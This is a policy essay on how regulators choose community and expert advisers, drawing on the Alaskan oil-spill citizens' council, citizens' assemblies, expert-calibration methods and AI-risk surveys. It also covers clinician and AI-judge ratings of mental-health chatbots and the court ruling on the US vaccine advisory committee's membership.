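According to PWSRCAC's *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (2025), the council's members are organisations, including commercial fishermen, fish farmers, Alaska Native corporations and villages, coalitions of environmental and recreational groups, the state chamber of commerce, two boroughs and seven cities. Each member names a representative and can replace that person at will. Representatives serve two-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. Government agencies attend without a vote.

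The oil industry funds the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC). In February 1990, before the Oil Pollution Act passed, local citizens signed a contract with Alyeska, the company that runs the pipeline and the Valdez terminal. The contract guarantees the council annual funding and independence for as long as oil flows, according to PWSRCAC's *About the Council*. The Act set the funding at up to $2 million a year, adjusted for inflation. It allows the contract to replace Congress's own scheme if the Coast Guard certifies each year that the council broadly represents the area. If Alyeska stopped paying, Congress's scheme would apply, and the companies would lose approval of their oil-spill plans unless they funded a council. This makes it hard for Alyeska to punish the council for an unwelcome report by withholding money.

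**Access and powers.** The council's managers meet Alyeska's every month, its staff help to evaluate spill drills, and it commissions its own research, but it can only advise. Under Congress's scheme, federal agencies would also have to consult a council before acting on the terminal, and a joint body of industry and government would have to give written reasons within five days for rejecting the council's advice. The law treats those duties as already met while the contract is in force. The citizens who negotiated with Alyeska in 1990 had asked for a similar "formal and verifiable process" to make sure that the company seriously considered their advice.

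The council may have affected tanker safety most clearly through the escort system, in which tugs accompany tankers through the Sound. Maritime Reporter (1993) described extensive input from the Alaskan citizens' councils on escorts, navigation and spill plans. The council helped the shipping companies, the Coast Guard and the state develop the system. But according to PWSRCAC's own report on escort tugs, the state regulator used its legal authority to require the system that was finally set up. A later risk study, which the council helped to steer, rated escorts as the most effective single safeguard. The National Research Council reviewed the study and counted stakeholder involvement among its strengths, but was "quite critical" overall. The citizens' council probably helped to make tankers safer, but nobody can separate its contribution from the regulator's.

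The council's influence is easier to trace at the terminal. Current and former Alyeska employees took safety concerns to the council, which commissioned an investigation and published a report in 2023 documenting unacceptable risks. Alyeska responded with internal reviews, an outside audit, more training and a review of overdue maintenance. This account comes from the council's own application for recertification, and the council says some employees are still reporting concerns.

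Action on other advice has been slow. Investigations between 2014 and 2017 found cracks and holes in the buried liners that are meant to catch oil if one of the terminal's 14 storage tanks leaks. In 2019 the council urged the state to make sure the liners would work, and it later paid for research on how to test them without digging them up. The state has given Alyeska until November 2028 to finish inspecting them.

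GAO's *Oil Spill Prevention* (1993), an early evaluation by Congress's audit office, found much more public involvement but also continuing mistrust. *Resources, political support, and citizen participation in environment policy* (Busenberg 2000) tested the idea that citizens' councils fail for lack of money and technical help. The council it studied had more of both than any other in the literature, but still had uneven success in getting its proposals adopted.

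### Who may speak for the group

The AIDS activists appointed themselves. One of them, who later went to medical school, told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Some activists were also patients or trial participants. But the leaders were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, while the epidemic also affected women, drug users and people with haemophilia. A prominent gay researcher asked what right the activists had to speak for a community he also belonged to.

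When an organisation supplies the spokesperson, its funders may have a stake in the advice. The people who held the FDA's patient and consumer seats, for example, were often active in groups that took drug-company money. A patient from a funded group may be sincere, but by funding some patients' groups and not others, companies can choose which ones have the staff and travel budget to attend.

Advisers who gain expertise can also grow apart from the people they represent. As leading activists mastered the science, the movement split into what another researcher, quoted by Epstein, called "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. Some colleagues accused the lay experts of losing touch with the people they claimed to represent. This is hard to avoid, because the skills that make a member effective on a committee also make them less like everyone else. The loss is modest for a member chosen for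 their knowledge, until their experience goes out of date, but a member chosen because they are exposed to the risk needs to remain answerable to somebody. The Alaskan council has no term limits, so it depends on member organisations being willing to recall a representative who has lost touch.

### Election, nomination and lottery

Election gives a representative the clearest mandate, but someone has to define the electorate, and there is usually no list of affected people. In practice, the people who vote are those who are organised. Activists elected some of their own to sit on the NIH's AIDS trial committees, and the NIH required this group to represent all the communities affected by HIV. The group became more diverse over time, though gay men still had the dominant role when Epstein wrote.

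When organisations nominate members, as in Alaska, those members have colleagues to consult and a body that can replace them, but people without an organisation are not represented. A seasonal worker in a fish cannery may be as exposed to an oil spill as the fisherman who supplies the cannery, but only the fisherman has an association with a seat. Whoever writes the list of organisations therefore largely decides who is represented. The same is true of the Advisory Forum under the EU's AI Act.

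Choosing advisers by lottery gives everyone a similar chance of serving. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly brought together 99 people, chosen at random to match the population. They heard from experts and campaigners on abortion, and in 2017 they recommended much wider access. In a referendum the next year, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. British Columbia's assembly of 2004 proposed a new voting system, which won 58% of the vote in a referendum that required 60%. Both cases suggest that randomly chosen people can work through a difficult public question and reach a conclusion that many other citizens accept. Neither assembly was asked to judge technical risks, so these cases don't show that such panels can do that well.

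Lotteries are also less random than they sound, because people can decline. For Britain's climate assembly in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. The organisers then picked about 110 to match the population on traits including age, education and attitude to climate change. They couldn't correct for whatever makes some people willing to spend several weekends discussing climate policy.

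A lottery is a poor way to find rare knowledge because a small random panel will often miss the few people who have it. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random panel of 50 people has a 61% chance of including none of its members. A randomly chosen national panel on the Chernobyl restrictions would almost certainly have included no Cumbrian hill farmers. Organisers can reserve places for the group or hold the lottery within it, but then they have to decide who belongs to it.

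How to choose community advisers depends on how the risk is spread. If it falls on a few identifiable communities, they can nominate or elect advisers whom they can hold to account, but a lottery is more defensible when the risk falls on nearly everyone. With either method, regulators still need to search deliberately for people with relevant knowledge.

### When almost everyone is affected

For an AI system that sorts patients in one hospital's emergency department, the affected people are easy to list, and a regulator could choose advisers from among them much as it would for an infusion pump. A general-purpose model affects its users, the people they write about, workers whose jobs change and anyone harmed by a criminal who uses it. Because almost everybody is exposed, exposure gives nobody a special claim to be an adviser. Affected people can still be chosen for their knowledge, but only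 of particular harms. Someone deceived by a fraudster using a cloned voice knows something about that fraud, but the experience doesn't teach them about AI in hiring.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 960 American adults that bears on what a panel of ordinary users would contribute. The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios, many based on reported incidents, to illustrate 12 ways in which generative AI can fail. Half the participants read only the beginning of a scenario, such as a user asking a chatbot for a nut-free recipe, and said what might go wrong. The other half also read about the failure and judged how likely it was.

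When asked what might go wrong, people mostly mentioned problems they could see on the screen. About 28% of answers described poor or unsatisfactory output, and 27% described invented information. Few mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect and use data, although both are common in reported incidents. One participant described AI as "non biased and fact based".

The sample partly explains this. Among participants, 93% used generative AI, far more than in the general population, and the few non-users were more likely to object to how companies gather data. Most scenarios also asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, which may have kept them from thinking of users as the danger. Participants may also have known about risks they didn't mention. Those who read about a failure caused by misuse tended to find it very plausible, and everyone who read about students handing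 in AI-written essays rated it very likely.

People also thought of many more harms when given a specific situation, including physical injury in the case of the recipe, than when asked about AI in general, where they worried about jobs, creativity and the environment. A regulator will therefore learn more by describing a particular use than by asking the public "what worries you about AI?" Even then, it should not rely on the public to discover risks that are not visible in the output, such as a model helping an expert attacker. The regulator will have to explain those risks to the panel before asking whether they are acceptable.

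The participants did not expect to manage these risks alone. Nearly half thought government should deal with the harms, and a similar share named AI companies. Very few mentioned auditors or oversight boards, the bodies a public adviser would be most likely to sit on.

Public input has changed the training of at least one major model. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic added a principle from that exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the written principles it used to train Claude 3, which it released the following year. The change was small. It concerned how a model should behave, not whether it was safe enough to release, and Anthropic decided which of the public's rules to adopt.

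### Participation as decoration

A sceptic could still object that consultation mostly helps the organisation doing it. A company or agency convenes a panel, does what it had already planned, and then cites the panel whenever anyone complains. The members have given up their time to make a decision look more legitimate than it was, and the public may scrutinise the organisation less because it thinks somebody else is doing so.

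The bentonite trial shows how easily advice can be wasted. The farmers correctly told the scientists that hill sheep would not do well if fenced in, but the scientists were free to ignore them without giving a reason. A duty to reply in writing would not have forced the scientists to agree, but it would have required someone to explain why they expected the sheep to be fine.

Advisers also need information that the other side would prefer to withhold. After a fire near one of the Valdez storage tanks in August 2023, the citizens' council asked both Alyeska and the state fire marshal for the investigation report. More than two years later, it had not received the report from either. Money helps, because a council that can pay for its own study of tank liners depends less on the operator's account. But Busenberg's finding suggests that money isn't enough.

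A connection to somebody with power seems to have made the most difference. State regulators could compel the escort system that the Alaskan council had helped to develop, and AIDS researchers couldn't run their trials without patients. Members of a public panel set up by an AI developer usually can't withhold anything the company needs, and often no regulator is waiting for their advice. The developer could put some pressure on itself by promising, before the panel meets, to publish the panel's recommendations with a reasoned answer to each. Outsiders could then check whether the panel had changed any decisions and, if it hadn't, whether the developer's reasons were good.

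## How to tell who is competent

A regulator that has decided to consult a psychologist or a former patient still has to choose which person to ask. The people choosing usually know less about the subject than the candidates do, so they can't simply check the candidates' answers. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/expert problem. It is hardest when two apparent experts contradict each other.

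AI risk is an extreme case of expert disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, puts it at effectively zero. At least one of them must be badly wrong, and their qualifications don't show which.

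### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions. To tell whether someone is an expert or only has a reputation for expertise, a novice can look at their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track record.

Novices can rarely test an expert's premises, but they can watch experts debate. If one side answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first side knows more. Goldman warns against relying on how quickly and smoothly an expert answers, since a well-coached witness can do the same.

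Debates about AI risk are hard to judge even in this way, because the two sides have often studied different things. Field surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The people least worried about catastrophe knew least about such ideas, while the most worried were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. Each side could therefore make the other look ignorant by choosing the topic. Unfamiliarity doesn't prove someone wrong, since an astronomer can reject astrology without learning its vocabulary. An official might learn more by asking each expert to state the other side's best argument and then answer it.

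Agreement from other experts is valuable only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who starts at even odds should be 80% confident in a claim after hearing this expert endorse it. How much a second expert's agreement adds depends on the ratio

P(second agrees | first agrees and the claim is true) / P(second agrees | first agrees and the claim is false)

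If the second expert is just as reliable and judged independently, the ratio is 80/20, or 4, and the novice's confidence should rise to 94%. If the second expert copied the first, the ratio is 1 and confidence should stay at 80%, no matter how many other experts also copied the first.

Field found two clusters of belief among AI experts. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, and the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own. Most of the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their agreement is weaker evidence for a regulator than the same agreement among ten people who had never met. The engineers on the other side may have learned their views from one another too. A regulator who counts the experts on each side will also find that the majority depends on the question. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that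 catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a university awards a degree to people who have mastered what it considers the basics. Credentials work well when everyone knows which discipline covers the question. No single degree covers AI risk, which may call for machine learning, biosecurity, psychology or nursing, depending on the harm. Credentials also go out of date quickly. Someone who finished a doctorate on language models in 2021 did so before ChatGPT existed, so a regulator should ask what they have worked on since.

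Interests are often easier to find out about than competence. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But knowing two experts' interests helps a novice choose between them only if one has a much stronger interest than the other. In a dispute about AI risk, both experts may have an interest, since an AI company's employee may own its shares and a safety researcher's grants may depend on funders staying worried.

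Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Hardly anyone today can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. If someone keeps making correct predictions that guessing would rarely get right, a novice can infer that the person knows something. The novice can then give some trust to the people this expert trained or recommends.

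Advisers have hardly any track record in predicting AI catastrophes. It is too early to check most of their forecasts, and someone who understood the models of 2023 may misjudge those of 2026. Advisers do have records on smaller matters, such as whether they foresaw how people would misuse a product, and regulators could ask for these records.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, questions whether weighing rival experts reliably leads novices to better-justified judgements. That doubt may be justified for a juror, who must rely on what the two sides present, but a regulator can also test candidates before appointing them.

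### Whether status predicts accuracy

Most committees choose members by reputation, experience and publications. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether these predict who gives accurate answers. The study ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology, ranging from near-beginners to people with decades of experience. After introducing themselves, participants privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected themselves and each other to answer questions on the workshop's subject. Each group then estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the organisers knew, discussed their estimates, and estimated again.

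The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings had a correlation of 0.85, even though in some workshops most people knew each other only from a short introduction. People with more years of experience got higher ratings in every workshop. But the ratings did not significantly predict accuracy in any workshop, before or after the discussion.

Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance, though the evidence is slightly more favourable to status than that. After discussion, the higher-rated people were more accurate in five of the six workshops, although the difference was almost nil in one of those. In one workshop of 20 people, the correlation between status and accuracy was 0.441, about the minimum for statistical significance in a group that size. The average correlation across all six workshops, weighted by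 size, is about 0.18, which would explain only about 3% of the differences in accuracy. Because each person answered so few questions, luck will also have hidden some of the real differences in skill.

The study shows that among people who might plausibly sit on a panel, the most eminent is often not the most accurate. Nearly everyone in it had some relevant training, so it doesn't show that people without training would have done as well. In every workshop, average accuracy improved substantially after discussion. The group's average answer was then about as good as that of its best-regarded member, or better. A regulator would therefore do better to appoint several competent people and run the discussion well than to hold out for one famous expert.

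Burgman and colleagues also answer the objection that distinguished people won't sit a test. Of the 124 who took part, only one refused to let the researchers use their answers.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed the best-known way of testing experts. His Classical Model mixes questions that matter to the decision with others whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the procedure.

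For each question, the expert gives three numbers. Suppose the question is what percentage of doctors in a certain trial accepted a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, and the expert answers 10, 30 and 60. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 10, a 50% chance that it is below 30 and a 95% chance that it is below 60. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

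If the expert judges their own uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into the four intervals in about those proportions over many questions. The calibration score measures how far they depart from them. With N questions, where sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in interval k and pₖ is the share expected, the organisers calculate

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

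An interval that caught no answers counts as zero. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as T. Roughly, this is how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Here are three imaginary experts who each answered ten questions:

| | Lowest interval | Second | Third | Highest interval | T | Score |
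|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |
| Expert C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |

For Expert A, the sum in the brackets is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or about 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. Expert B is badly overconfident, because eight of the ten true answers fell outside B's ranges when only about one should have. All ten fell inside Expert C's ranges, perhaps because the ranges were too wide, but ten questions are too few to rule out luck.

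An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges. Cooke's method therefore also scores how narrow the ranges are, and multiplies the two scores to set each expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers then use these weights to average the remaining experts' answers to the real questions.

The results suggest that testing experts is worthwhile. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications from 2006 to March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting the experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative answers than weighting them equally. In an earlier experiment described in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly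 better than their students on technical questions, which suggests that the method can detect expertise.

The same paper objects that some early comparisons gave Cooke's method an unfair advantage. The researchers judged the combined answers by the method's own scoring formula, on the same questions they had used to set the weights. This didn't test whether the weights would work on other questions. A fairer test sets the weights on some questions and scores the result on the rest. Even then, the test questions must all have known answers, while regulators often need to ask about something that has never happened. An expert can be well calibrated on last year's incident counts and have no idea how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is.

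Calleo points out that the formula assumes the test questions are independent, but organisers often ask about the same quantity in several places or years. One unexpected event can then push up all the correct answers, so a well-calibrated expert may miss most of them. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real social-science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

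Burgman and colleagues suggest drawing test questions from unpublished data. An AI developer has plenty, such as the results of safety tests on its previous model. It could ask candidates to predict how often testers got past the model's safeguards, or how often users noticed its mistakes. But if that model was more capable than anyone expected, many of the predictions would be wrong for the same reason, so the organisers would need questions about several models and kinds of use.

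The method also works only for advisers whose judgments can be checked against a true value. It can test a nurse's estimate of how often colleagues override an alarm, but not an ethicist's view on how many false alarms are worth accepting.

### Forecasters and AI specialists

Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. They have the track records that AI specialists lack, but they usually know less about AI. The two groups disagree most about disasters, and specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes.

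In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters answered many of the same questions. The forecasts about human extinction run to the end of the century, but the outcomes of some shorter-term ones are now known. Both groups gave AI less than a one-in-ten chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so that July. The specialists were somewhat less wrong than the superforecasters. One question isn't enough to decide which group to trust, and skill at predicting AI's mathematical ability may not carry over to predicting harm. But the result does show that a good general forecasting record doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts about AI.

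### Who counted as an expert in the 2026 Delphi study

A Delphi study asks experts for anonymous ratings, shows them one another's ratings and reasons, and lets them revise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 people from 37 countries, run in late 2025. On average, participants gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

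"Catastrophe" covered more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion or a comparable harm to, for example, democracy. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks in this way, because they are probably correlated and nobody asked the participants about the total. The figures summarise the participants' beliefs, so their value depends heavily on who took part.

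To qualify, a participant needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Relevant jobs included posts at AI laboratories, safety organisations, government AI agencies, think tanks and universities. Widely circulated preprints and policy documents counted as research contributions. Participants then decided for themselves which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

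These tests measure involvement in the field but don't check whether a person's judgements have been accurate. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, self-ratings matched reputation closely but did little to predict performance. Recruitment may also have biased the sample. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. Most of the other participants presumably came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that the participants are not forecasters with a record of accuracy. The study's estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten.

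Participants rated how vulnerable 14 industries are, including health care, finance and education, but the criteria did not require them to have worked in those industries. A nurse who had used an AI triage tool every day for five years would not have qualified without a job or publications in AI risk, so the health care ratings are mainly the opinions of people who study AI.

The agreement in the final round is also weaker evidence than 272 separate opinions would be, because by then participants had seen how the others had voted. The exchange may still have improved their judgement, as discussion did in Burgman and colleagues' workshops, but there the researchers could compare the revised answers with the truth.

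The study still helps show which risks specialists worry about and why, but using its percentages as failure rates in a safety assessment would be a mistake.

### Psychiatrists who disagreed

For many decisions about AI, regulators and developers need experts to judge examples more than to make forecasts. For example, developers ask clinicians to rate chatbot replies, then use the ratings to train models or to decide whether the models are safe enough. If competent clinicians rate the same reply very differently, the result depends on which clinicians the developer happened to hire.

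In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four AI models to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm. They used written descriptions of every score and had a 90-minute session to practise together and discuss their differences.

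They still agreed poorly. The researchers measured inter-rater reliability, or how closely judges agree when rating the same items, with the intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and by a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. Replies about suicide, self-harm and hallucinations were among the most disputed. Scores for replies about suicidal thoughts differed from the average by about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

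That gap is small, and the low reliability figures partly reflect the material, because if most of the replies are about equally good, even modest disagreements between raters will outweigh the differences between replies. But some of the disagreements were large and consistent. For example, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for how clear the chatbot made its limits, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague had given a 4.

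In interviews, the psychiatrists explained why their marks differed. The stricter one gave a high mark only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More broadly, one psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, another whether it would keep the person talking and willing to seek help, and the third whether it suited the user's culture. One of them said there is no objective test for a good response.

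These psychiatrists seem to disagree about what a chatbot ought to do, and more training in the scoring scale would not necessarily change that. Averaging the 2 and the 4 gives a 3, which neither of them thinks is right. Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers report how far their raters agreed and ask raters to state their approach before they start scoring. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for caution or human review.

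### Clinicians who agreed

The result was very different for VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. The clinicians agreed well and were unanimous on three-quarters of the ratings.

The headline figures from the two studies are not directly comparable, because they come from different statistics. Both teams also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, however, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

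| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists, chosen for their different approaches | Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists from one company |
| Material | 360 single replies | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Scale | Eight factors, scored from 1 to 5 | Five dimensions, rated through a 30-item checklist |
| Checks during rating | None reported | Feedback after every 30 conversations |
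| Overall alpha | 0.147 | 0.77 |

The instrument probably explains much of the gap. Raters using VERA-MH mostly look for particular behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. One item of serious concern puts the chatbot in the worst category for that dimension. Two clinicians can apply such a rule the same way even if their views on therapy differ.

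The rubric's definitions also settle the point that divided the psychiatrists. Under VERA-MH, a chatbot that fails to remind the user it is an AI is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm. Strict and lenient raters would both have to tick that box to follow the rule, so their agreement would not show that the rule was right.

The raters' backgrounds may matter too. The VERA-MH raters worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that hosts the benchmark and employs its developers, so they may have shared training and habits, while the psychiatrists were deliberately drawn from varied backgrounds. The material also differed. A long conversation gives a rater more evidence, and VERA-MH's simulated users ranged from no suicide risk to immediate danger, which may have made some failures more obvious. The VERA-MH clinicians agreed most about an older model, GPT-4o, and less about newer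 ones with longer, more complex answers.

Neither study gave both rubrics to both groups of clinicians. If the three psychiatrists agreed when they used the VERA-MH checklist, the instrument would be the main explanation. Even with the checklist, clinicians disagreed roughly a quarter of the time. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

Writing a rubric and applying it are different jobs that call for different people. The writers should include clinicians who disagree with each other and people who have been suicidal, because the writers decide what counts as safe in every line. VERA-MH's developers consulted outside experts and people with such experience. The raters who apply the rubric mainly need to be consistent, and a short test on conversations that others have already rated can show whether they are.

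### Whether an AI judge can replace a clinician

Applying a fixed rubric is also the job an AI model can most plausibly take over. Bentley and colleagues gave the clinicians' checklist to four models and compared their ratings with the clinicians' majority view. Alpha ranged from 0.77 to 0.82, and GPT-4o, the study's main judge, scored 0.81. Adding GPT-4o as an extra rater barely changed the group's overall agreement. An AI judge looks like a reasonable substitute for clinicians in routine checks on thousands of conversations, which no team could read.

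An AI judge is less safe as the only check. When most of the clinicians saw a high potential for harm, the AI judges agreed 77% to 85% of the time, so they missed 15% to 23% of the cases a safety assessment most needs to catch. The users were also simulated, and clinicians rated the realism of how they communicated at an average of 2.9 out of 5. An AI judge might therefore do worse with real people, who can be vaguer about their intentions.

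Running an AI judge again adds almost no evidence that its first rating was right. When each model rated the same conversations five times, its alpha with itself was between 0.92 and 0.98, so in Goldman's terms the later runs are close to being copies of the first. Judges from different companies are more independent, but they were trained on much of the same text and may share its mistakes. Bentley and colleagues advise against letting a model be the only judge of its own conversations and suggest pooling several judges.

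Regulators could also weight AI judges by performance, as Cooke does with people. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tried this on language models answering questions and found that the weighting gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness. Questions with known answers helped identify unreliable models and distinguish models that were equally accurate but differed greatly in confidence.

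Clinicians still have to supply the known answers for a mental health chatbot, and those answers can become outdated when a new model fails in ways the rubric doesn't mention. A developer that uses an AI judge should therefore keep giving clinicians a random sample of conversations to rate without seeing the judge's scores. At least some of those clinicians should work outside the company, and they should be free to report dangers the form doesn't cover.

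## Fair balance on a panel

Competent people can still make a bad panel. Ten excellent cardiologists would miss much that matters about an infusion pump, and ten people with the same outlook may all overlook the same risk. American law therefore also regulates the membership as a whole. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, which covers most groups of outsiders that advise federal agencies, requires each committee to be "fairly balanced". The balance has to cover both the members' points of view and the functions that the committee exists to carry out.

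### Points of view and functions

Balance of functions means that the members can together do the committee's job. The international panel on the 737 MAX lacked this balance because it had to consider maintenance without a maintenance expert. Balance in points of view means that people with different positions or interests have a voice. Federal courts have read this half of the rule as requiring some representation for people directly affected by a committee's work. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), a ruling about the government's vaccine advisers, relies on that reading.

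The two kinds of balance can conflict. A committee on childhood vaccines needs members who can analyse evidence on how many infections a dose prevents and how often it causes harm. Its advice also affects every family, including those who distrust vaccines, but few people who study vaccines for a living share that distrust. An agency that fills every seat with specialists will probably leave that view out, while one that reserves several seats for it may have to accept members who know less about vaccines.

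Courts can ease the conflict by looking first at the committee's function. In 1983 a coalition of anti-hunger groups challenged a panel of business executives whom President Reagan had asked to find savings in government. The coalition wanted seats for people who depended on federal food programmes. It lost because the panel's job was to apply private-sector management to government, which executives could do. The law requires fewer viewpoints when a panel's official job is narrower, so whoever defines that job largely decides what counts as balance.

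### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends how Americans should use vaccines to the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who can reject its advice. But once the director adopts a recommendation, most health insurers must cover the vaccine. The committee also decides which vaccines a federal programme buys for children who might otherwise go without.

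On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. He announced the first replacements two days later and added more in September and January. In December the new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn and leave the choice to parents if the mother had tested negative for the virus. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups, which were already suing over Kennedy's vaccine policy, expanded their case to challenge the appointments.

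On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended 13 of the 15 appointments and the committee's votes while the case continued. The ruling is preliminary, so Murphy found only that the medical groups are likely to win.

Murphy began with the committee's charter, the founding document that FACA requires every committee to have. The charter told the health secretary to choose people who knew about immunisation practice and public health, or had expertise in using vaccines, doing vaccine research or assessing vaccines' safety and efficacy. On the most generous reading, six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines, and two of those six got the benefit of the doubt:

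| Members | What the judge concluded |
|---|---|
| 6 | No evidence of any relevant vaccine expertise. They included a psychiatrist, an emergency doctor and a transplant surgeon. |
| 3 | Some arguably relevant experience, but not enough to count as expertise |
| 4 | No finding that they were unqualified |
| 2 | Assumed to be qualified, because Kennedy had appointed them after the groups asked for the stay |

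The government replied that every member had an advanced degree and that together they came from "a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds". Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, but thought a wide range of experts was no use if most knew little about vaccines. Murphy also denied that such a committee could be balanced in its points of view. On this reasoning, people outside the relevant scientific community can't represent the range of opinion within it.

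The count of six rests on limited evidence. The government had given the court little more than the short biographies on the committee's website, and Murphy acknowledged that fuller evidence might show more expertise. Some of the individual judgements are also debatable. One of the three members in the middle group was an epidemiologist who had researched tuberculosis and other infectious diseases for more than twenty years. That person might have met the committee's own plan for a balanced membership, which listed "multi-disciplinary expertise in public health" as a qualification. Under the plan, selectors also had to consider nursing and consumer issues. Requiring every member to be a vaccine expert would exclude most consumers, though a committee with a dozen vaccine experts could easily include a consumer as well.

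The way Kennedy chose the members also counted against the government. Under federal regulations, agencies are supposed to work out which viewpoints a committee needs and then search widely for people who hold them. ACIP's selection process had usually taken about two years, and a steering committee reviewed each applicant's CV, letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms. The first new members were announced less than four months after Kennedy took office, and the department published no call for nominations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The government argued that the regulations weren't binding. Murphy answered that ignoring them was still strong evidence of a breach of FACA, and that the department had acted arbitrarily because it never explained why it had abandoned its own procedure.

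The old process had a weakness too, because people already well connected in the field were the most likely to hear of a vacancy. The committee emailed its call for candidates to 30 partner organisations, current and former members, academic centres and other contacts in vaccine science. This kind of search should find competent members, but it could easily miss critics who are also competent.

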